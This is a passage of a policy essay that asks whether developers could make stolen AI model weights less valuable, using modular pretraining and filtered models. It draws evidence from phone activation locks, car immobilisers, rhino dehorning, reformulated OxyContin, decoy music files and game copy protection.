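Some customers, such as vaccine researchers, legitimately need knowledge that the developer would rather keep from thieves. The developer could sell most people a model without that knowledge and offer the complete model only to customers it has vetted. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 already divide customers this way, but they share one underlying model, so someone who stole the weights of either would probably get much the same knowledge.

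Training a separate filtered model for every group of customers would be very expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper method, in which one training run produces a main network and several removable modules. They made modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Five versions of the model, one without any module and four with one module each, performed about as well as five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the training computation. Removal became more effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The researchers don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

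They also found that a developer could train a filtered model once, then fine-tune a copy on the withheld material for approved users. This is convenient for the owner, but a thief with the same material could fine-tune a stolen copy of the filtered model in the same way.

| What the developer offers | Main cost to the developer | What a thief could still take |
|---|---|---|
| Only a filtered model | Filtering, and sales to customers who need the missing ability | The general model; no complete version exists |
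| A filtered model for most customers and a fine-tuned copy for vetted ones | Fine-tuning and a second set of servers | The complete copy, or the documents used to make it |
| One model with a removable module | About 5–6% more training computation in Shilov and colleagues' test, and separate servers for the module | The module, and any complete checkpoints |
| A filtered model, with a private library of documents for vetted customers | Building and guarding the library | The library, though much of it may be public |

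O'Brien and colleagues suggest a private library of documents. A filtered model can still use knowledge it doesn't contain if it is given documents that do, which is the main weakness of filtering but an advantage for an owner who keeps those documents private. The library may not fully replace what a model learns in training, particularly when a customer doesn't know which documents are relevant.

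Separate servers cost more to run than one shared set because some will sit idle when few approved customers are using them. The developer also has to pay for vetting and will lose some customers who fail it or don't want the delay. But to devalue a stolen copy, the developer has to keep the module off ordinary servers altogether. Roland and colleagues' design would also let the developer use one shared set of servers, by loading the complete model everywhere and switching the module on only for approved users. That would work against misuse by ordinary customers but not against theft, because an intruder who copied a server's memory would get the module as well.

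The module then becomes the obvious target for anyone who wants the dangerous ability. In Roland and colleagues' model with 800 million weights, each module had about 49 million, so a thief could copy one much faster than the whole model. Deterrence depends on how well the developer guards the module, as it does with the unlocked master of a locked model. The rival firm can ignore the module and steal the version that serves everyone else.

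## Stolen phones and cars

Phone and car makers have tried to make their products useless to a thief who lacks the owner's password or key. Thieves have had more than a decade to respond to each measure. They could still profit from a locked phone in several ways, which manufacturers have gradually been blocking. The car lock stopped the easiest way of stealing a car, and European law required it in every new car.

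### The first phone locks

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. An iPhone has to contact Apple's servers before anyone can set it up. If the owner has turned the lock on, nobody can set the phone up again without the owner's Apple account password, even after erasing it. The lock became the default a year later with the iPhone 6, according to Consumer Reports (2015).

In the 12 months after the lock appeared, iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, and London officials said that smartphone theft there had halved, according to Fortune's *Those 'kill switches' on smartphones are working* (2015). The officials who announced these figures were campaigning for laws to require such locks, so they had a reason to credit the locks. London's figure also covers every make of smartphone, and many of those phones had no lock, so something else probably contributed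 to the fall.

A report from the same campaign in 2014 separated Apple phones from Samsung ones, few of which had a comparable lock at the time. KSL's *Crime data show iPhone 'kill switch' cuts thefts* gives the main figures:

| City | Periods compared | Apple | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | January–May 2014 with a year earlier | Robberies down 19%, grand larcenies down 29% | Robberies and grand larcenies up more than 40% |
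| San Francisco | Six months before and after the lock | Robberies down 38% | Robberies up 12% |
| London | Six months before and after the lock | Thefts down 24% | Thefts up 3% |

The San Francisco and London figures compare a spring and summer with an autumn and winter, so the season may explain part of the change. The gap between iPhone and Samsung thefts is better evidence than the drop in iPhone thefts, because the season and the amount of policing should affect both brands. But a gap can open either because thieves stop stealing iPhones or because they steal Samsung phones instead.

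In New York, the jump in Samsung thefts suggests a good deal of displacement. There was probably much less in San Francisco, where thieves had been taking far more iPhones than Samsung phones (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014, *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*). If they had been taking five iPhones for every Samsung phone, the percentages in the table would mean 190 fewer iPhone thefts for every 12 additional Samsung thefts.

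Phone crime did not fall in every city. Priezkalns's *Smartphone 'Kill Switch' Is No Cure for Crime* cites Wall Street Journal figures for the six months after the lock appeared. Phone crime fell in Austin, Oakland and San Francisco, but the number of stolen iPhones in Seattle rose by 32%. Local conditions evidently mattered a lot, and three cities whose officials wanted to publicise a success are not a representative sample.

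### How thieves got round the lock

Ten years later, phone theft in London was rising fast. Police recorded 67,146 phone thefts and robberies in 2023, based on figures in The Independent's *Stop releasing phone thieves who reoffend, Met police chief urges courts*, and about 81,400 in 2024. By then most iPhones had the lock turned on. An Apple executive told British MPs in June 2025 that 91% of the company's UK users had it on, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

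London's Metropolitan Police gave Apple the details of 4,177 stolen iPhones to find out what had happened to them. *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts* reports that 70% had the lock on, yet 84% later connected to Apple's network. At least 77% of the locked phones must therefore have connected, even if every phone without the lock did. Four-fifths of the connections were abroad, most often in Algeria and then China. A locked phone may also contact Apple when a buyer tries and fails to set it up, so a connection doesn't prove that the phone was in normal use. But a Met commander told the MPs that about three-quarters of exported phones appeared to be in use.

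Thieves had found at least two ways past the lock. Some watched owners type their passcodes in bars, then stole the phones and used the passcodes to take full control of them. Others used illicit software that restored a phone to its factory settings despite the lock, as 9to5Mac's *Apple working with British police to tackle iPhone theft* describes.

British mobile networks refuse to connect any phone whose serial number is on a shared list of stolen devices, but thieves got around this by exporting the phones. The Met told the committee that the block works fairly well in Britain, but that only about 10% of the world's networks belong to the scheme, with few members in north Africa or the Far East. The block therefore removes little of a phone's value to a gang that can ship it abroad.

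Stolen phones kept much of their value. A stolen phone that costs £1,000 to £1,300 new sold for £300 to £400 on London's streets. Overseas buyers sometimes paid more than the British price of a new one within days of the theft, according to The National's *Tech giants given police deadline on plan to make stolen phones impossible* (2026). An exporter who bought a phone for £350 and sold it for £1,000 would have £650 to cover unlocking, shipping and profit. The lock could deter him only if bypassing it cost most of that £650, but a program that works on thousands of phones costs very little per phone.

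Street thieves also risked little. In 2025 the Met identified and dealt with a suspect in only 0.9% of thefts from the person and 6.9% of personal robberies, according to LBC's *'You need to give up'*. The commander described teenagers on stolen bikes taking 10 or 20 phones in one outing. When theft is this quick and safe, it remains worthwhile until phones lose nearly all their value.

A stolen phone can also have value that no lock on the handset removes. Four members of a smuggling network convicted in November 2024 used stolen phones to get into the owners' bank and cryptocurrency accounts, and police estimated that they took about £5.1 million.

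#### The argument over parts

Apple and the police disagreed about how many stolen phones end up as spare parts. The Met thought most were sold whole. Dion Price, who runs Trustonic, a company that locks phones for networks and lenders, said 7% to 9% were broken up for parts worldwide. Apple's representative said the company had seen significant reuse of what it believed were stolen parts, and he promised the committee evidence.

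Whether buyers wanted whole phones or parts affected what each of them would have to do. The Met wanted Apple and Google to block stolen phones from their online services by serial number, which would be most useful if buyers wanted whole phones. Apple was reluctant, partly because fraudsters might get other people's phones blocked, and argued that focusing on serial numbers would miss the trade in parts. Price was selling a lock that does not prevent that trade. The Met's position fits the street price best, since few handlers would pay £350 for a phone they could only dismantle, although a screen for an expensive iPhone can sell for several hundred dollars.

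As the lock on the whole phone improves, the resale of parts matters more. Apple extended Activation Lock to parts in late 2024. Katarina Zotovic, a digital forensics analyst, told the MPs that, as she understood it, a part from a locked phone still works in another phone, but less well. She also feared that lower prices would lead gangs to steal more phones to keep up their income, and that only removing nearly all the value would help. But in the London price data that Draca and colleagues studied, thefts fell on average when goods became cheaper. She may well still be right that a modest loss of value would accomplish little.

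### London in 2026

In March 2026 the head of the Met, Sir Mark Rowley, told phone companies to make stolen phones unusable by 1 June or face a law that would force them to (Bennett, in *Met chief tells tech giants to make stolen phones 'unusable bricks'*). That month, Apple's iOS 26.4 update turned on Stolen Device Protection by default (9to5Mac, 2026). The feature is meant to stop thieves who know the passcode. When the phone is away from familiar places such as the owner's home, it also requires the owner's face or fingerprint for sensitive changes, and it delays some of them. Apple also blocked the illicit reset software, with help from the Met's data on stolen phones.

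In June, Rowley said that the share of stolen phones being reactivated had fallen from about 80% to 20% or less. This may be right, but he gave no sample size, and phones stolen in the previous few weeks had less time to be reactivated. Exporters used to resell phones within days, so under the old pattern most reactivations would have happened by then. However, some exporters may now be storing locked phones until someone finds another way to unlock them. In its written announcement, the Met said only that a "significant number" of phones in a recent sample had not been reactivated.

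Even a fall this large would leave thieves with a substantial reward. Suppose a handler pays £350 for a phone he can resell whole and £100 for one he can only break up for parts. If 80% of stolen phones can be reactivated, thieves get an average of £300 per phone. If only 20% can be, they still get £150. Stopping three-quarters of the reactivations would therefore halve the reward. If thefts responded to price at the rate Draca and colleagues found, they would fall by roughly a fifth, though that study covered much smaller price changes.

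#### Did theft fall faster after the change?

Recorded phone thefts and robberies in London fell from 49,136 in January to August 2025 to 39,793 in the same months of 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). The force's earlier announcement, *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*, gives a fall of 6,700 for January to May, which leaves a fall of about 2,600 for June to August.

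| Period | Offences | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 81,439 | Up about 21% |
| 2025 | 71,867 | Down 12% |
| January–May 2026 | About 25,800 | Down 20.6% |
| June–August 2026 | About 14,000 | Down about 16% |

If Apple's change were responsible, the decline should have sped up as more owners installed the update and more thieves found that they couldn't sell the phones. It slowed slightly instead. Revisions to the figures could account for some of the difference, but there is no sign of a sudden drop.

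The decline also began well before March 2026. In the spring of 2025, thefts were about 15% lower than a year earlier and robberies 13% lower. The Met was putting far more effort into fighting phone theft by then. In September 2025 it arrested suspected members of a ring that it believed had smuggled up to 40,000 phones to China in a year, as many as 40% of all phones stolen in London, according to The Independent's *Police disrupt smuggling ring in 'largest-ever' phone theft crackdown*. The Met also used drones and fast electric bikes to chase thieves, and the number of officers in the West End doubled.

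The location of the decline also points to policing. Westminster, the borough that includes most of the West End, had 4,500 fewer offences in January to May 2026, two-thirds of the citywide reduction. Phone theft fell by 46% there but by only about 10% in the rest of London. Apple's lock works the same way in every borough, but the police concentrated on the centre.

The new security may still have had an effect. Some owners will have been slow to update their phones, and thieves need time to notice that buyers are paying less. Price told the MPs that thieves usually take six to nine months to react when his company's locks make a network's phones unsellable, and the figures end five months after Apple's update. A comparison of iPhone and Android thefts since March would be a much better test, as would the current street price of a stolen iPhone, but the Met's announcements include neither.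 IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* suggested that thieves might turn to Android phones but gave no figures on whether they had.

### Engine immobilisers

The evidence on cars is much stronger. An electronic immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition, so a thief can't start the engine by joining wires under the dashboard. The European Union required one in every new passenger car from October 1998. An immobiliser works partly by preventing theft, since a car that won't start is hard to take away. But it also makes the car less valuable to a thief who doesn't have the key.

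*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) measured the effect using thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. Manufacturers made the device standard in different models at different times between 1995 and 1998, so the study could compare cars of the same model built before and after the change, adjusting for each car's age and for the overall level of car theft each year. Most owners hadn't chosen whether to have the device, so the result is unlikely to reflect more careful people buying better protection. The same comparison isn't possible for Activation Lock, because existing iPhones received it through a software update.

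The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the reduction in car theft at 40% after accounting for thefts that shifted to cars without the device. The 2013 version gave 46% to 50%, but it treated changes in logarithms as percentage changes. Converted correctly, its main estimate is about 37%.

Before the rule, thieves took about 0.5% of Dutch cars each year, so a car that stayed on the road for 14.5 years had roughly a 7% chance of being stolen. Reducing that by 40% prevents about three thefts per 100 cars, or one for every 34 immobilisers. At €50 per device, each prevented theft cost about €1,700. Van Ours and Vollaard cite estimates of €5,000 to €12,000 for the cost of a car theft to society.

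The device worked best on cheap cars. Thefts fell by about half for small and economy models and by just under 30% for mid-sized ones. For executive cars, which cost around €50,000, the estimated fall was only 15%, and the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Before the change, thieves stole new executive cars about four times as often as the smallest new cars.

The earlier formula would predict this. Stealing a key or hauling a car away on a truck takes about the same effort and money whatever the car is worth, so an obstacle that deters a joyrider may add only a minor expense for a professional with a buyer waiting. Police investigators also reported that people who wanted a ride home after a night out gave up more readily than those who stole cars for resale, though van Ours and Vollaard treat this evidence as anecdotal.

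### Protecting every car or phone

As long as many older cars had no immobiliser, thieves could steal those instead. In the 2013 estimates, converted in the same way, thieves took cars with the device about 37% less often than before the change, and cars without it about 30% more often. If thieves would otherwise have found the two groups equally attractive, fitting half of all cars would have reduced total thefts by less than 4%, and fitting 90% would have reduced them by about 30%. The estimate for older cars is imprecise, so these totals are rough, but they show how much the results of a partial rollout can understate a measure's eventual effect.

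A mandatory rule shortened this period. By 2010, almost 90% of Dutch cars had an immobiliser, compared with about a third in the United States, where manufacturers could choose whether to fit them. Motorcycle theft, which would have been an obvious alternative for some car thieves, did not rise in the Netherlands.

Displacement was probably milder because thieves couldn't see whether a car had an immobiliser. They could guess from the number plate, which shows roughly when a Dutch car was built. Cars made just before the switch had lower theft rates than slightly older ones, perhaps because thieves assumed they had immobilisers too.

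Price described the same pattern among phone networks. When one network adopts his company's lock, theft moves to its competitors, and theft falls across a country only after all the networks have joined. The company registers a phone's serial number before anyone buys it. Each time the phone starts, the system checks whether the owner has reported it stolen, and erasing the phone or installing new software doesn't remove the lock. In Mexico, he said, one customer's losses to theft, fraud and unpaid instalments fell from 35% of the phones it financed to under 1% in 18 months. He was promoting his own product, and many of those losses came from customers who had stopped paying rather than from street thieves. But the movement of theft between networks fits what happened with Samsung phones in New York and older cars in the Netherlands.

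### Theft of keys and passwords

Once cars wouldn't start without their keys, some thieves stole the keys from showrooms, from jackets in restaurants and changing rooms, and from owners' homes. Stealing a key takes more time and carries more risk than hot-wiring a car, and only a minority of car thieves seem to have switched. Thieves took about ten years to learn to reprogram a car's electronics so that it would start without the original key, and this still required preparation and technical skill. Over the years van Ours and Vollaard studied, immobilisers remained about as effective in newer cars as in the first cars to have them.

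Keyless entry then gave thieves a way to use the key without taking it. A keyless car unlocks and starts when it detects a radio signal from a key nearby. In a relay theft, one thief holds a receiver close to the house where the key is, and an accomplice retransmits the signal beside the car, which responds as if the key were there. The immobiliser still works, but it doesn't stop the theft because it receives the real key's signal. The Dutch data end in 2008, so they can't show how much of the 40% reduction this technique has since undone.

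In October 2026 the Met reported early signs that London's phone thieves were making a similar move, with more of them trying to get passwords from owners as phone security improved. They contact victims on another device, posing as an organisation they trust, and ask for the account details that will unlock the phone. Some use threats instead. A gang can do this from abroad after the phone has left the country, and sending a false message is far easier than breaking into a house for a car key.

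The immobiliser may also have held up better than the original phone lock because thieves have less time to defeat it. A car thief has to do so on the street within minutes or haul the car away on a truck. A phone thief can give the phone to a specialist who works on it for weeks, and anyone with a stolen file of weights could do the same. However, a stolen iPhone still has to contact Apple's servers before a new owner can use it, so Apple can close a loophole after the theft. But the servers accept a correct password however the thief got it, so thieves have more reason to go back to the owner for it when a locked phone is worth less.

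## Rhino horn and reformulated opioids

Phone locks and immobilisers are meant to make the whole product useless to a thief. Wildlife managers have cut the horns off thousands of live rhinos, and the maker of the painkiller OxyContin changed its pills to make them harder to misuse. Dehorning and the new pills removed only part of what poachers or drug users wanted, so the results show how people respond to partial devaluation.

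### Dehorning rhinos around Kruger

A vet can saw most of the horn off a sedated rhino without causing it pain. *Dehorning reduces rhino poaching* (Kuiper, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 reserves in the Greater Kruger area of southern Africa from 2017 to 2023. Poachers killed 1,985 rhinos there in that time, about 6.5% of the population each year. Eight of the reserves dehorned a total of 2,284 rhinos.

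The reserves decided for themselves whether and when to dehorn, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. But seven of them each dehorned almost all their rhinos within a month or two: two in early 2019, two in late 2019 and three in mid-2022. The researchers looked for a sudden change in poaching at those dates, allowing for the trend beforehand. They estimate that poaching fell by 78%, with a 95% range of 38% to 92%. An unrelated event is unlikely to explain a drop at all three dates, and no other protective measure changed abruptly at the same time. A broader model, which covered all 11 reserves and allowed for ten other kinds of protection, gave a similar estimate of 75%. Poachers also entered the reserves less often after dehorning, which suggests that many knew about it and stayed away.

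Dehorning was also cheap. From 2017 to 2021 the reserves spent about $74 million protecting rhinos, mostly on rangers, dogs, cameras and access controls. Dehorning accounted for about 1.2% of this. Repeating the $570 operation every 18 months costs $380 per rhino per year, compared with total spending of $3,120.

The law enforcement measures contributed to more than 700 arrests. Kuiper and colleagues found no statistical evidence that these measures reduced poaching, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Corruption is one likely reason for the difference between these measures and dehorning. A bribed employee can tell poachers where the cameras and patrols are, which weakens enforcement but doesn't make a dehorned rhino more valuable.

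### Why poachers still kill dehorned rhinos

A vet who dehorns a rhino has to cut above the growth plate, which leaves 5 to 15 cm of horn. The front horn then grows by 5 to 6 cm a year, so after 18 months a poacher can take another 8 or 9 cm. Managers therefore have to sedate each rhino and trim its horns every one to three years for the rest of its life, according to *Horn today, gone tomorrow* (Madliger, 2021).

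Kuiper and colleagues recorded 111 dehorned rhinos killed by poachers, 107 of them in Kruger National Park in 2022 and 2023. On average, only 50% to 55% of the park's rhinos had been dehorned in the previous 18 months, and poachers killed horned and dehorned animals at similar rates. The researchers suggest that gangs from neighbouring Mozambique may be more willing than South African gangs to kill rhinos for their horn stumps, and less able to hunt elsewhere.

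The incomplete coverage probably mattered too. A poacher who expects half the rhinos to have full horns still has good reason to enter the park. By the time he finds a dehorned one, he has already done most of the work and taken most of the risk, so he may shoot it just for the stump. Still, the share of the park's rhinos that poachers killed each year fell from 7.5% to 3.4% after dehorning.

Law enforcement may also matter more than the estimates suggest. Kuiper and colleagues expect that without it, poachers would probably keep killing rhinos for stumps and regrowth, because they would risk so little. Dehorning reduces what a poacher gains, but poaching still has to be risky. A developer that partially devalues its model weights would need ordinary security for the same reason.

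Some poachers may have moved elsewhere. Poaching across the 11 reserves as a whole was lower when more rhinos had been dehorned, so they didn't all just move to the reserve next door. But Kuiper and colleagues cite some evidence of a shift to Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park, South Africa's second most important refuge for rhinos, so the 78% probably overstates the benefit to rhinos across the country. It's also unclear how well dehorning would work if poachers couldn't find horned rhinos anywhere else, since stumps would then be the best horn available.

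### Dyed and poisoned horn

The Rhino Rescue Project in South Africa tried to spoil the horn while leaving it on the animal. According to The World's *Poisoning rhino horns doesn’t hurt the rhinos* (2015), technicians sedate the rhino, drill three holes in the horn and inject poison and dye under high pressure. They have to repeat this after about four years because the horn keeps growing. The dye was meant to make the horn worthless for ornaments, and the poison, a mixture of drugs that kill parasites, to make it unpleasant to swallow.

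Ferreira, Hofmeyr and colleagues (2014), in *Chemical horn infusions*, examined samples from five pairs of treated horns and found that the dye hadn't spread through any of them. When the researchers asked the Rhino Rescue Project about this, it said it had never cut through a treated horn to check. The survey *Poaching Detection Technologies* points out that the dye stays in the drill hole, so traders can clean the horn and sell it.

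Even if the dye had spread, poachers would have had trouble seeing it. They often work in poor light, and mud and blood can hide the drill hole. They also sell to traders, not to the people who consume the horn. Some traders knowingly sell fake horn at high prices, so they would have few scruples about selling treated horn. People who take horn as medicine swallow a small dose mixed with other ingredients, and probably wouldn't notice the drugs. If a few did fall ill, poachers would have to hear about it through traders, who had every reason to keep quiet. The price paid to poachers might therefore not fall at all.

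Ferreira and colleagues also warn that if buyers did learn to avoid treated horn, untreated horn would become scarcer and more expensive, increasing the reward for killing an untreated rhino. Dehorning could have the same effect, since it also reduces the supply of good horn.

The project's supporters counted on publicity to convince poachers that the horn was worthless, but there is little evidence that it did:

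- By April 2013, poachers had killed 4 of 230 treated rhinos, or 1.7%. The national rate that year was 4.8%, but the margins of error overlap.
- In Sabi Sand, a reserve in the Greater Kruger area, poachers killed 3 treated rhinos and 37 others between March and December 2013. The reserve had treated about 15% of its white rhinos, so poachers who ignored the treatment would have killed about six treated animals. Chance alone would produce three or fewer about one time in eight.
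- In two reserves near the Mozambican border, illegal entries fell from 29 in the three months before treatment to 5 in the three months after. But law enforcers had killed an armed poacher just before the treatment, and earlier poaching had left fewer rhinos to hunt.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the method is "an ineffective deception". The conservation charity Save the Rhino also says that it doesn't work, and adds in *Dyeing rhino horn and elephant ivory* that no airport scanner had yet detected a horn because of the dye. Ferreira and Hofmeyr worked for South Africa's national parks service, which opposed the project, and both later took part in the dehorning study. That might have biased their judgement, but it doesn't explain why the dye didn't spread in any of the five pairs of horns.

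The treatment didn't spoil the horn, so its failure isn't evidence of how poachers would respond to a hidden defect that worked. But the supply chain shows why such a defect might not deter them. Similarly, a hacker who steals model weights to sell will be deterred by a hidden defect only if he expects buyers to discover it and pay less.

### Making OxyContin harder to crush

OxyContin is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone. Each pill releases a large dose over 12 hours. People who misused it crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once, then swallowed, snorted or injected it. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the old pills and replaced them with a version that turns gummy when crushed.

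The pills' price stayed the same, and patients who took them as directed got the same pain relief. The new formula made the pills less useful to people who misused them, but those people could still swallow too many, and some defeated the formula by baking, freezing or soaking the pills.

Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, according to Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*. To measure the effect on heroin deaths, they compared states where misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Before the reformulation, the yearly misuse rate ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island, so the reformulated pills should have had a greater effect in states like Rhode Island.

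Until 2010, heroin death rates were similar in high-misuse and low-misuse states and followed the same trend. After the change, they rose much faster in the high-misuse states. Alpert and colleagues estimate that each percentage point by which the new pills reduced misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. At that rate, a fall of 0.4 points would add about 1.2 deaths per 100,000, more than the national heroin death rate in 2010. Their estimates imply that the new pills may account for as much as 80% of the threefold rise in national heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no effect on total overdose deaths.

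Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used a statistical test to find the months when the trends in oxycodone prescriptions and heroin deaths most likely changed. Prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb steeply in September. Shipments of seven other opioids showed no significant downturn in that quarter, so a general crackdown on opioids is an unlikely explanation.

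Evans and colleagues then divided the states into four groups by their oxycodone use and heroin deaths before 2010, using heroin deaths as a rough measure of how easy heroin was to buy. Heroin deaths accelerated most where both had been high. Nationally, deaths from heroin and other opioids combined showed no clear change in trend. Evans and colleagues therefore conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pills prevented, but their evidence is only consistent with one-for-one replacement and does not establish it. In states with heavy oxycodone use but little heroin, combined deaths grew more slowly after the reformulation, and the difference from states with plenty of both was statistically significant.

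### Heroin or generic pills?

Later research questioned whether OxyContin users had switched directly to heroin. Other companies sold generic oxycodone, which contained the same drug and was still easy to crush, but the public sales data didn't separate it from OxyContin. The Washington Post won a court order that released records of individual shipments. Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, used the records to show that OxyContin made up only 3% of the oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, or about 20% after adjusting for strength.

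Zhang and Guth compared 379 metropolitan areas and estimate that generic oxycodone replaced 68% of the lost OxyContin sales in areas where OxyContin misuse had been high. Heroin deaths later rose more in areas with heavy exposure to generic oxycodone. After controlling for generic oxycodone, they found no such link with OxyContin exposure. When they left generic oxycodone out of the analysis, OxyContin exposure appeared to predict heroin deaths, as in the earlier studies. They conclude that reformulated OxyContin had no overall effect on deaths from heroin or other opioids.

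Zhang and Guth's study doesn't settle the matter, because no national survey measured misuse of generic oxycodone directly. They relied on a question about Percocet and two similar brands, assuming that people who took generic pills would answer yes. Areas with a lot of OxyContin misuse also tended to have a lot of generic misuse, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Evidence from West Virginia also suggests that the supply of other pills mattered. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* (Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues, 2024) found that the rise of heroin and fentanyl in the state's overdose deaths fitted a turning point in late 2011 or early 2012 better than one soon after OxyContin was reformulated. Total shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone, another common painkiller, had peaked in the third quarter of 2011. But the study covers only one state, and the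 closer match in timing doesn't prove that falling shipments caused the rise.

The number of heroin deaths caused by the reformulated pills therefore remains uncertain. There is much better evidence that OxyContin misuse fell and that many users switched to another opioid.

### Why demand moved to substitutes

The new pills made one product less attractive but did not treat addiction. People dependent on opioids still needed a supply, and they had good alternatives. Generic pills contained the same drug. The inflation-adjusted price of heroin had fallen from more than $3,000 per pure gram in 1981 to less than $500 in 2012, and dealers had begun delivering it in suburbs and small towns. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of that group had moved to heroin. Only 3% of all respondents said they had stopped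 misusing drugs.

The benefits may be greater in the long run if fewer people become addicted. But Evans and colleagues roughly estimate that this would prevent only about 120 deaths a year, and that it could take a decade or more to reach that level.

Someone who wants a model for cyberattacks may respond to devalued weights in much the same way, by downloading a free model or distilling a commercial one. The developer would have deterred a theft, but the attacks could still go ahead. A fall in thefts could then be as misleading as the 40% fall in OxyContin misuse. Devaluation would reduce harm more if the thief wanted an ability that no free model had and was hard to copy by distillation, just as the new pills seem to have done more good where heroin was scarce.

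## Pirated files, stolen card data and hijacked AI accounts

Songs, games and card numbers are more like model weights than stolen phones are, because anyone who has them can copy them for almost nothing, while only one person at a time can use a phone. A pirate with one good copy can therefore supply everyone else, but an owner who wants to spoil the supply can make bad copies just as easily.

### Decoy songs

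In the early 2000s, record companies paid specialist firms such as Overpeer to fill music-sharing networks with decoys. Liang, Kumar and colleagues studied the practice on KaZaA in *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems*. KaZaA was then the most popular network, with more than 3 million active users on a typical day. A decoy firm took a new song, damaged it and put large numbers of copies on the network under the song's real name. Often the firm inserted tens of seconds of white noise in the middle. Some decoys were relabelled old recordings. People who downloaded a decoy without checking it then shared it from their own computers.

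In May 2004, the researchers collected details of nearly every copy of seven recent hits. They downloaded the most common versions and used a program to mark as bad any that wouldn't decode or whose length differed from the CD's by more than 10%. For two of the songs, they then listened to the versions that had passed and found that 7% to 8% of those were bad too, so the figures below are slightly low.

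| Song | Copies found | Bad copies | Copies with a user rating | Bad copies among those rated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Band | 1,816,663 | 77% | 0.8% | 52% |
| Naughty Girl | 631,387 | 69% | 1.1% | 49% |
| Tipsy | 853,688 | 61% | 1.6% | 17% |
| Toxic | 650,529 | 52% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Where Is the Love? | 448,987 | 38% | 1.8% | 4% |
| Hey Ya | 734,108 | 37% | 1.8% | 21% |
| Ocean Avenue | 174,106 | 19% | 1.5% | 7% |

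Most of the damage must have been deliberate. Users sometimes spoil a song by accident when they copy it from a CD, but that would affect old songs as well as new ones. For three of the five older hits the researchers checked, less than 2% of copies were bad.

KaZaA let users rate files, but fewer than one copy in 50 had a rating. This was a bigger problem than inaccurate ratings. Figures from Liang and colleagues suggest that the ratings were informative. For every song, a copy with a good rating was less likely to be bad than the average copy, and for "Toxic", 2% of copies with good ratings were bad, compared with 52% of all copies. Liang and colleagues still conclude that the ratings were ineffective, partly because the decoy firms seem to have given their own files good ones.

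Users could also avoid bad files by choosing the version with the most copies. *Content Availability, Pollution and Poisoning in File Sharing Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Christin, Weigend and Chuang, 2005) tested this on four networks, using titles that nobody seemed to be attacking with decoys. On KaZaA's network, many of the files were bad by accident. The researchers repeatedly searched for one song there and tried to download the 30 versions with the most copies, and on average they had a good one within 20 minutes. People tend to delete bad files and keep good ones, so the good ones accumulate copies.

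They then added decoys to their measurements in a simulation, to see what it would take to defeat this filter:

- If every decoy is different, none has many copies, so all of them rank low. They work only when they crowd the real files out of the search results altogether. For a song with 100 real results, that takes about 9,900 decoys, perhaps on each of the network's many hubs.
- If the attacker makes about ten copies of each of 30 to 40 decoys, they rise to the top of the results. That takes only 300 to 400 files per hub, but users can defeat it by sharing a list of known fakes.
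- If the attacker also keeps replacing those decoys with new ones, the list is always out of date. Christin and colleagues knew of no system in use at the time that would have stopped this.

Neither study measured whether decoys made people give up. If a user picks copies at random and a share x of them are bad, it takes 1/(1 − x) downloads on average to get a good one. That is 1.2 downloads for "Ocean Avenue" and 4.3 for "My Band", which is annoying but not much trouble for a free song. One persistent user complained in the comments on Princeton CITP's *Can P2P Nets Be Poisoned?* of having spent about a week trying to download two songs and receiving a corrupt file every time.

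A developer whose weights had leaked could try the same thing by publishing thousands of damaged copies under the same name. Each failed attempt would waste far more of a downloader's time and bandwidth than a bad song does, since a frontier model takes up terabytes. But the first person to find a working copy could post its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which others could use to recognise that copy. KaZaA users posted such codes on message boards. Decoys would therefore probably delay the spread of leaked weights by days or weeks, and they would not stop a thief who took the original from using it.

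### A game that broke slowly

Decoys waste a pirate's time while he looks for a good copy. With the PlayStation game *Spyro: Year of the Dragon*, Insomniac Games tried to waste it after he thought he had one. The studio's previous Spyro game had ordinary copy protection, which checked for an original disc, and pirates cracked it in little more than a week. In *Keeping the Pirates at Bay*, Dodd (2001) explains what he and his colleagues added to *Year of the Dragon*.

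The new game repeatedly calculated checksums, numbers that change if anyone alters the program. A cracker can fool a single checksum by adjusting a few other bits until the total comes out right, so the programmers ran several over overlapping stretches of code. They also scattered the calculations through the game so that a cracker couldn't remove them all in one place.

When a checksum was wrong, the game kept running but quietly removed eggs and gems that the player had collected, usually from a level other than the current one, until the player could no longer open the later parts of the game. It also crashed in odd ways, and the European version switched languages at random. Dodd assumed that crackers rarely play a game for long and would release a crack as soon as the opening levels worked.

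Several faulty cracks came out. Some pirates hadn't played far enough to notice a problem and insisted that the cracks worked, while others blamed the crackers or their own discs. A working crack took more than two months, and one for the European version took another month.

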